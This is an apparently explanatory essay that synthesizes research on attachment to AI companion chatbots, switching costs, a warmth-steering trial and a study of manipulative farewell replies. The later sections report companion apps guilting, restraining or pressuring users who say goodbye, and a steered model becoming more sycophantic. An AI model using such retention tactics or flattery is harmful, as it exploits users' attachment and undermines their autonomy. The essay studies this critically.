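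Chen, Xue and colleagues came closer to asking what people would lose by leaving. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), they used Chinese social media to recruit 52 people with emotional ties to an AI, and interviewed them. One question was how the participants would feel if their entire chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. Thirty-three described negative reactions to losing access to the AI or to its loss of memory, although this count seems to mix imagined losses with real ones. The researchers did not check whether these people were less likely to leave.

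### Three users who stay

The three kinds of switching cost fit into Rusbult's equation. If a person leaves when commitment falls below zero, then she leaves when ALT − SAT is greater than INV, meaning that the alternative beats the present relationship by more than she would lose in the move. With switching costs in place of investments, a user leaves when

*B* − *C* > *P* + *F* + *R*

where *B* is how good the best alternative looks to her, *C* is how good it looks to carry on with the companion, and *P*, *F* and *R* are the procedural, financial and relational costs of leaving. This treats every factor as equally weighty and assumes that the user compares them, so it is only a rough sketch of a real decision.

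Three imaginary users, Ana, Ben and Carla, each talk to a companion until the early morning and are falling behind at work. Each user's best alternative is to quit and spend the evenings some other way. In invented scores on an arbitrary scale, the companion gives each of them 8 points of comfort and does 5 points of harm.

| Invented scores | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort from the companion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
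| Harm that the user notices | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carrying on, as the user sees it (*C*) | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Best alternative (*B*) | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Gain from leaving (*B* − *C*) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Procedural cost (*P*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial cost (*F*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relational cost (*R*) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost of leaving | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Ana has friends who would be glad to see her, and she knows the companion is bad for her. She stays because she can't bear to lose it. If her relational cost fell to zero, she would leave, because the total cost of leaving would be 2 and the gain would be 6.

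Ben also knows about the harm, but he has just moved to a town where he knows nobody. Removing his relational cost wouldn't make him leave, because his gain of 1 would still be less than the remaining costs of 2. If he had Ana's friends, he would gain 6 points by leaving and would go.

Carla has friends and only a mild fondness for her companion, but she blames her job for her tiredness. If she noticed how the late nights were affecting her, the gain would rise from 1 to 6 and she would leave too. People in harmful human relationships can also have trouble recognizing the harm. A participant in *Meeting Prevention Beyond Awareness*, a study of young adults' views on dating violence, had thought such behavior ridiculous in other couples but acceptable or forgivable when it happened to her.

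A company's records would show three people with the same heavy use and no cancellation, but only Ana stays because of the bond. Asking the three how attached they are would help, but it wouldn't be enough to establish why each one stays. Suppose Ben were as attached to his companion as Ana is to hers, with a relational cost of 7. He would be attached, harmed and still using the app, so he would look exactly like someone trapped by attachment. But he would stay even if the attachment vanished, because he would still have no better alternative.

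The bond could also keep Carla with her companion in a way the table doesn't show. If she were very fond of the companion, that fondness might be why she blames her job, just as committed partners overlook each other's faults. Her relational cost could then appear low because she has never seriously thought about leaving, even though the bond kept her there.

Other users may decide that leaving is worth what they would lose, then open the app again that night. The inequality predicts that these users will leave, so it can't explain why they return. Victims of violent partners interviewed for *The Invisible Abuser* said they knew the relationship harmed them but felt pulled back anyway, and many compared this to addiction. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* likewise said that their relationship with a chatbot felt like a drug they could not quit.

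## How repeated use of a chatbot creates attachment

In 1993, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addicted people who decide to give up a drug go back to it because they want it more and more, whether or not they still enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens to people who talk to a friendly chatbot every weekday for a month.

### Liking and wanting

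Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the urge to get it or continue it. They usually go together. Someone who enjoys a television series wants to see the next episode, and stops watching when it gets dull.

People with an addiction can come to want a drug more without liking it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In other people, liking may fall. Either way, the gap between wanting and liking is a sign of dependence, because pleasure no longer explains how strongly the person is drawn to the drug. A user who talks to a chatbot only because she enjoys it should gradually stop as she enjoys it less, but if she also comes to want it more, she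 could keep using it.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to cues they associate with the drug. The resulting urges come in bursts, sometimes without the person noticing, and can return months after the person stops. They can lead someone to use the drug again despite sincerely wanting to quit. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

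Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction, but they now think it also fits some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters. If it fits some companion users too, it could explain why they go back after deciding to leave, because a notification could trigger an urge that their decision hasn't weakened.

### How the researchers varied a chatbot's warmth

Interviews with attached users can't show that chatbots create attachment, because people who attach easily may be the ones who keep using them. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and acted as if it were invested in the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

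A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, to add to the others partway through. They used about 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. If *h* is the model's own list at the chosen layer and *v* is the steering vector, the altered model continues its calculation with

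*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose of warmth. A dose of 0 leaves the model as it was, a dose of 1 adds the whole vector and a dose of −1 subtracts it. The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how warm and personal the chatbot was rose in a straight line with the dose, and its replies stayed coherent.

Written instructions to be friendly or formal would have been simpler, but a participant could undo them by asking the chatbot to change its manner. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

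However, raising the dose of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% as the dose went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from being agreed with.

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the four-week trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 finished. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned participants a dose, a type of conversation and a memory setting. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, while the other half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of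 their earlier conversations, while the other half started afresh each time. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are less reliable than comparisons within a trial.

The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

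### Less enjoyment and more sadness at parting

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All the ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
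| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from lower ratings of the warm versions, which fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about three points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session.

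Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, or nearly six points between the first week and the fourth. It rose slightly faster at higher doses, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Over the same month, their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens, but people in those relationships continue to get something in return.

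Warmth and repetition both seem to have contributed to the attachment. The evidence for warmth is stronger because the trial randomly assigned who got a warm chatbot. The trial had no comparison group that did a paid daily task without AI for the month, so it is hard to know how much of the rise in sadness was due to chatbots. 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, and some might have been sorry to see any pleasant routine end.

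Attachment, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found it unsettling when a chatbot gushed or claimed to have a life of its own. The companion that is hardest to give up may therefore be only moderately affectionate. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unaltered model to the peak.

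Emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot more than political ones did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of the reliance gap may be due to the questions, which asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone who has been talking about her job has more reason to do either than someone who has been debating policy. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts also grew, from 4 points to 9.

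Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. But memory had no detectable effect on liking and mostly none on attachment, perhaps partly because the warm versions seemed to remember people even when they couldn't. Four weeks of short conversations also leave little to remember, so the result may not hold for a companion with years of shared history.

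Participants who had talked to a warm chatbot for four weeks said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and so did those who had discussed emotional matters. In the single-session trial, neither warmth nor topic had a detectable effect on this intention a month later. Repeated use may create this demand, but the four-week participants answered on their last day, whereas the single-session participants had not spoken to the chatbot for a month. The effect of four weeks' use might also have faded after a month.

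Participants were asked about seeking AI companionship in general, and those who were sadder about parting from the trial's chatbot were more likely to say they would seek it. If attachment to one chatbot increases the desire for any AI companionship, repeated use could make it harder to quit chatbots without making it harder to switch between them. The trial did not measure whether participants later sought AI companionship.

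### Whether the sadness amounts to dependence

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking for the chatbot and distress at separation changed. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but grew less sad about parting. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew sadder about parting, which the researchers call a dependency profile. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fitted this profile. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, it was one more in every 11.

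"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The researchers sorted people by whether each feeling went up or down, so someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly could count as dependent. These people also had not necessarily lost control of their use, which the study fixed at a few minutes a day.

Sadness is also a questionable measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge argue that distress at going without a drug is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. Wanting in their sense is an urge, often triggered by cues that the drug is within reach. In their example, flight attendants who smoke typically start to crave a cigarette only as a long flight nears its end. Participants in the chatbot trial grew sadder as their access was about to end, which looks more like missing someone than craving. A better test of wanting would be whether people tried to use the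 chatbot when they had not planned to, but the trial allowed only scheduled conversations.

The warm versions of the chatbot left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation than the cold versions did, but after a month there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. Had the warm versions helped people, the case for dependence would be weaker, because people would have had a good reason to want more. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can create attachment without lasting benefit, but not that the attachment was harmful.

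### The optional goodbye

Participants can easily report sadness on a survey, so Kirk and colleagues also tested their behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so anyone who said goodbye spent a little extra time without extra pay.

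After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye. This choice was associated with greater reported separation distress, which averaged 66 out of 100 among those who said goodbye and 36 among those who left straight away.

On average, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones (p = 0.387, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference this large). Like attachment, goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but they were also fairly common with the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

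After a month of use, 44% of people said goodbye to the chatbot. The odds were half as high after a single session, which works out to about 28%. Since those people had only just met the chatbot, much of the 44% may be politeness. The increase is consistent with growing attachment, but people were not randomly assigned to talk once or for a month.

Like any forced ending, the test can't show how many people would have stayed if they had been given the choice.

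### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found out what people do when they are free to stop. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants took screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued.

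| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 65 | 65 |
| Carried on after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still going four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A 2026 paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that this complicates the view that companions are inherently addictive. That conclusion is fair, since 78% of the Replika group had no continuing habit after three weeks of almost daily use.

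But a person who has stopped using Replika may still miss it. Guingrich and Graziano asked about continued use and its duration, not about sadness at parting, so their result is compatible with the rise in separation distress that Kirk and colleagues found. People may become somewhat attached to a chatbot within a month and stop using it anyway. If so, attachment of this strength would be a weak barrier to leaving.

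The study may also have limited how attached participants became, because the researchers asked the Replika group, for security, not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive or identifying. Confiding is a large part of what attached users describe, and people who haven't confided in a chatbot have less reason to return to it.

Participants who said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike over the following weeks (a correlation of .40). Loneliness on the first day made no detectable difference. If wanting company also leads people to download companion apps, such people will make up a much larger share of the apps' users than of the participants in a study that assigns people to use a chatbot.

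### Paid newcomers and people who choose a companion

Both studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and Guingrich and Graziano paid $20 an hour, with a bonus that rose with the number of days participants used the chatbot. Payment keeps people in an experiment who would otherwise drop out, but it also gives them a reason to use the chatbot that has nothing to do with the chatbot itself, and that reason disappears when the study ends.

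*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that assigned 89 paid participants to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about personal matters for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Ratings of attachment rose by 61% from their starting level in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 64. One participant said, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

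She was not typical. Only 36 of the 89 people agreed at the end that they felt attached, and many of those whose attachment had risen denied that it was emotional. Their dependence on AI rose no more than the comparison group's. They became more comfortable asking AI for help with stress and personal problems, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with 114 of these people a year later. Those who had spent five weeks in emotional conversations did not differ detectably from the others in problematic use, dependence or social motives for using AI. With groups of 69 and 45, the follow-up could have missed a small effect.

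Participants' own reasons for using AI were more informative. Those who at the end of the experiment had reported any social motive, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. So did those who had used AI to escape from stress or other problems. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Suh and colleagues found that using it to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency. These shares are uncertain because the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the problematic use scale includes turning to AI for relief from helplessness or anxiety. Scores were low overall, with only 7 of the 114 participants above the midpoint.

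People who choose a companion seem to stay longer. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered a second survey about a year after the first had stopped using chatbots. In the Replika group, more than three-quarters did not continue for even a few days. People who choose a companion have their own motives, pick or design a character they like, and can talk for hours when they most want to, whereas paid participants are assigned a chatbot and a ten-minute task. The trials therefore probably understate how attached a willing user can become.

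Surveys of existing users, by contrast, miss people who tried a companion briefly and lost interest. Results from paid newcomers may apply reasonably well to people who try a companion out of curiosity, but they are a poor guide to someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years. No trial has randomly assigned people to that kind of use.

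## What a user loses by moving to another companion

A user who has talked to the same character every night for two years can install a rival app in a minute, but she then has to start over with a new companion or try to bring the old one with her. She loses something either way, and how much depends on what she was attached to.

### The partner, the brand and the self

In a companion app, the product is the partner, so a user who gives up the software also loses her confidant. A bank customer, by contrast, can be fond of one cashier while disliking the brand and having no feelings about his current account, and the account works as before if the cashier retires.

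The brand often matters much less to users than the companion does. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews to study people whose companions mostly run on general assistants such as ChatGPT. These people tended to see the company as an outside force acting on their companion. When the company's restrictions got in the way, some rebuilt the companion on a competitor's model, which they call "porting".

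One interviewee's companion, though, was Anthropic's Claude model itself, with no invented character, so this person could not leave Claude without losing the partner.

A user may also lose the character she plays. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analyzed 22,374 discussions in Character.AI's main Reddit community. They describe users as both performers and directors, who play a character of their own while shaping the one they talk to. When the married man who role-played as a prince uninstalled the app, he lost both his knight and his own role as the prince.

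This self may be easier to move than the partner, because the user supplies it. The man could be a prince again in another app, although the new knight would not know about their earlier adventures. Some of what people learn about themselves also stays with them after they leave. One young user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. Ma and colleagues studied how people build these identities, but not whether the thought of losing them keeps anyone on Character.AI.

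### What a user can take along

The user who tried out pronouns appears in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, in which Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) study Reddit posts. They propose that three things make a companion seem like a particular individual: it responds to what the user has just said, shares a past with the user, and has a recognizable personality.

Whether a user can move these depends on how the software works. To produce each reply, a companion app typically sends a language model text that includes a description of the character, some saved memories and the recent conversation. The model then writes the reply. A user can often copy the text but rarely the model, because the company keeps it on its own computers.

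**Responsive replies** come from the model, so a user can't export them. She loses little if she mainly wants someone to answer at two in the morning, because any modern chatbot will do that, but she may lose a lot if she is attached to a particular way of answering. Lee and colleagues' participants found Claude kind and understanding but less spontaneous than their companions had been on GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. They said Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a "frat-boy" manner. The same character description can therefore produce noticeably different companions on different models. Some apps also let companions send messages unprompted or speak aloud, and the user loses these features if the new app doesn't have them.

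**Shared history** is easier to copy, at least as text. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when the study recruited companion users, only Replika and Character.AI let people export their data. Users of other apps can still take screenshots or copy conversations by hand.

Even when a user has saved their conversations, the new app has to give the model the right parts at the right moment, because a model can only take in so much text at once. The model Hwang and colleagues used for their chatbot could take in about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. A user and companion who exchanged 2,000 words a night would reach that limit in twelve days. Many newer models can take in far more, but apps still have to select from a history of several years. Lee and colleagues' participants kept "memory documents" about their relationships, and some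 regularly pruned them to stay within the limits.

**A stable persona** is easiest to copy when the user wrote it. Many services let users write a description of how a companion should behave, which they can then paste into another app. But some of Lee and colleagues' participants preferred to discover their companion's character through conversation, and one hesitated to control the companion's behavior at all. Such users have less to paste, but they can ask the companion to summarize itself or look for its character in old conversations, as one user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study did "in agreement with this chatbot". A summary can still miss small habits that made the companion familiar.

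Technically skilled users can instead run an openly released model on their own computer, where no company can change or withdraw it. But the companion will still answer differently unless it already ran on that model. The user also needs suitable equipment. When someone on the Chinese social network RedNote recommended running a model this way, another user replied that they didn't have a computer.

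Users who move their history to another companion also give a second company the same secrets, without any assurance that the first will delete them. Some users put privacy ahead of their bond with a companion. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), one user refused to hand over an identity document "just to chat to a trained model".

### Whether the copy seems like the same companion

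Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the exchange about local models in *When AI Companions Disappear*. They analyzed 89 RedNote posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, from the months around July 2026, when several large Chinese services withdrew companions that users had created. Many users tried to move their companions elsewhere.

Results varied among users who moved their companions. One user said that after the move, the companion no longer seemed aware of their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another still heard loving words but felt no warmth in them. A third compared the change in the companion's manner to losing a lover for a second time. But one user could still talk naturally with a companion that had details from their earlier conversations. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the memories in a new setting and felt that the companion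 had returned.

Yuan and colleagues can't tell how common each result was, and they didn't test the rebuilt companions. These users had to move, whereas people who switch by choice usually have a reason to prefer the new service and may judge the copy more kindly. They can also keep the original while they try the copy. RedNote users advised each other to do this in case the old service came back.

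People disagreed about whether moving protected the relationship or betrayed the original companion, and some objected to moving at all. Some called those who moved to one particular app traitors, though this was partly about a boycott of the app's owner, which also owned a service that had withdrawn companions. Still, a user who thinks of a copy as a replacement could feel disloyal even if the copy is very good, and better export tools would not change that.

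### Teenagers who paid, copied and rebuilt

To find signs of overreliance among teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for relevant keywords. They gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, or heavy use with attempts to recover. This left 9,884 posts.

A language model then flagged posters who were probably aged 13 to 17. It treated a stated age as strong evidence and mentions of parents, teachers or exams as supporting evidence. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labeled. Nobody verified the posters' ages.

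The researchers removed duplicates and very short posts, then had a language model pick out passages, prioritizing those about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. They kept only passages that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Software grouped the quotations by meaning, and two researchers reviewed the groups, kept 53 topics and arranged them into seven themes.

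One theme was that companies' design and business decisions turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. In one post, a user who had become attached kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. The payments give a rough idea of how much avoiding that loss was worth to the user. They are not a financial switching cost, since canceling would save money. If someone thinks a month of conversation is worth $5 but pays $20 for it, avoiding the loss must be worth at least $15 to them. The post gives no such figures, so we can't tell how much of the payment was for enjoyment and how much was to avoid loss.

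One user copied old conversations into a second account to continue with the same characters. Another used an AI coding tool to build a version of the platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. These users put a good deal of work into keeping a particular companion, which suggests that they would not have accepted just any chatbot as a replacement.

One user said they could recreate their character on another service but it would not feel like the same companion. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase this as a prediction, so the user may never have tried. But the expectation could keep the user from switching even if it is wrong.

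These accounts show what the barrier can look like, but not how many teenagers face it. The theme appeared in 584 of the 3,930 posts, or 15%, but that theme also covers complaints about updates, content filters, privacy and technical failures. The search was also more likely to find posts by people with problems. A teenager who was fond of a chatbot, got bored and moved to another would have had little reason to write a post that scored highly.

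### A generic chatbot after four weeks

If companions were irreplaceable, people who have one should feel little for a plain chatbot. Hwang and colleagues tested something close to this. They first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI about their companions. Then 110 of them talked once a week to "Study Bot", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to listen and respond. It had no designed personality, but it could draw on the participant's earlier sessions.

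People's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted their feelings about Study Bot. For instance, those more attached to their Replika also tended to be more attached to Study Bot. The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically detectable difference.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
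|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
| Expected distress at losing access | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |
| Intimacy of what they disclosed | 0.96* | 1.01* | 0.80* | 0.54* |

By the fourth week, the study could no longer detect the gap in attachment, but only 84 people remained, and the data would also fit a gap of half a point. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can quickly develop the same kind of relationship with a new chatbot as they have with their own. If so, switching should be fairly easy for many users.

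The first-week result makes this less convincing. After a single conversation, participants rated their attachment to Study Bot only 0.30 points below their attachment to a companion that many had used for over a month. They can't have bonded much in one session. They may have brought expectations from their own companion, as the researchers suggest, or they may warm to any chatbot or give high ratings on any questionnaire. Less engaged participants were also more likely to drop out, which would raise the later average ratings.

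The gaps in intensity and distress barely narrowed, and these two are closest to a relational switching cost. The intensity scale included the statement "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", and the distress scale measured whether people would feel restless or troubled if someone stopped them using the companion. Study Bot remained well behind on both. A new chatbot may therefore offer much of the same comfort within a month, while the user still thinks of the old one as irreplaceable.

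People in the study were adding a chatbot for $6.50 a week and could keep their own companion, which is much easier than replacing it. To measure what users lose by switching, researchers would have to follow people who had moved to another companion.

### The work of training a new companion

For some users, the effort of starting again matters more than the loss of any one companion. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* draws on interviews with 25 Chinese-speaking adults, most of them women in their twenties, who had formed close relationships with chatbots and had used them for an average of six months. Several had abandoned a companion after its personality changed.

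The participant who gave up AI relationships after her last AI boyfriend broke down said that training new ones "time and time again" left her with "a strong sense of powerlessness". She is the only quoted participant who clearly gave up companions altogether, so her account doesn't show how often this happens.

Her decision makes sense if we think of training as an investment. While a companion works, the hours she has spent training it are a reason to stay, because she would have to spend them again on another. Once it breaks, those hours are lost whether she stays or leaves, and training another would take just as many. Suppose training takes six weeks, as it did for one of the Replika users described earlier. She would spend about an eighth of her time training if each companion lasted a year, and nearly half if each lasted only three months. If companions break often enough, quitting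 becomes more attractive than switching.

Easier export could save her some of this work. Switching products would be easier, but she would also have less reason to quit AI companions altogether.

### Tied to one companion or to companions in general

A user can be attached to a product, to a particular companion or to having a companion at all, and the strength of these attachments can differ. The 24-year-old who compared Replika, Nomi and Kindroid by their features seemed only weakly attached to any one product. If he wants companionship in general, he may switch products easily but still find it hard to quit. That would fit the link Kirk and colleagues found between sadness at parting from one chatbot and interest in AI companionship generally.

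Another user may love one character and have no interest in others, which would make it very hard for her to switch. But if she lost that character, she might give up companions altogether, as a widow who loved her husband may not want to remarry. The woman who tired of training AI boyfriends was different, because until then she had been willing to replace them.

Lee and colleagues' participants who ported their companions were strongly attached to a character but only weakly attached to the company. Attachment could even give them a reason to switch, if another company's model let the companion behave more like its old self. It would still make it hard to give up the companion altogether, whichever company's model it ran on.

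A company's cancellation records can't show whether a user gave up her companion or moved it to another service. When someone cancels ChatGPT and rebuilds her companion on Grok, OpenAI loses a customer, but she may be talking to the same companion that evening.

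## What companion apps do when users try to leave

Many people close a chatbot without a word, but some say goodbye first, which gives the app a chance to reply in a way that may make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular companion apps respond to these goodbyes and whether the responses keep people talking.

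Researchers first searched three sets of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". People said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 12% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and therefore among the users who were most involved. In some of the longest conversations, more than half of users said goodbye.

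### How six apps replied to a goodbye

The researchers then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper describes the 1,200 farewells as real, but only the apps' replies were. Two of the researchers read every reply and judged whether it was manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

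PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. Flourish produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

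| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: something good is coming | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
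| Restraint: the user may not leave | The companion grabs the user's arm in role-play | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% |

The most common tactic, a reply such as "You're leaving already?", is also one of the mildest. A friend might say the same thing, and few people would call it manipulation. Emotional neglect and restraint are harder to excuse, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies.

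Most conversations also end without a goodbye. If 11.5% to 23% of conversations include one, and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain such a reply. This estimate is rough because the goodbye rates mostly come from other chatbots. The share would be higher for people who have long conversations. The test also used new accounts or fresh conversations, so it can't show how a companion replies to someone it has talked to for a year.

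A chatbot's manipulative wording can emerge from the model without a designer intending it, as Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) point out in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. Their paper lists 37 dark patterns, which are design choices that deceive or manipulate users and may undermine their autonomy or well-being. On three of the apps, De Freitas and his co-authors chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will naturally object when the user leaves. But companies choose the model, its instructions and which characters to promote. Joshi and colleagues take differences between platforms as a sign that design choices matter, and the gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish is large.

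Fixed text in an app is easier to attribute to the company than a chatbot's replies are. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, a companion app called Cute AI shows users a plea not to leave, with two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Character.AI has put similar pressure on people who were deleting their accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes a 2025 version of its dialogue box, which warned users that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". Users saw this reminder of the relationship they would lose just before deciding whether to leave the product, not merely when ending a chat.

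### How much longer people stayed

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot they had built on GPT-4 in the style of a companion app. Each participant then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. The researchers didn't test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them a bonus for any extra time but told them about it only afterwards.

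All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The table gives averages for what participants did after the reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

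The paper's headline result is that manipulative farewells raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 after a neutral farewell to 3.60 after the line about "one more thing". The multiple is so large because people hardly wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic produced between three and four extra messages, averaging about five words each, and kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

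Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to. Someone who has to get up for work may have a stronger reason to leave than someone whose paid session has just ended. But a user who is fond of a companion may find its pleas harder to ignore than a stranger's.

### Curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment

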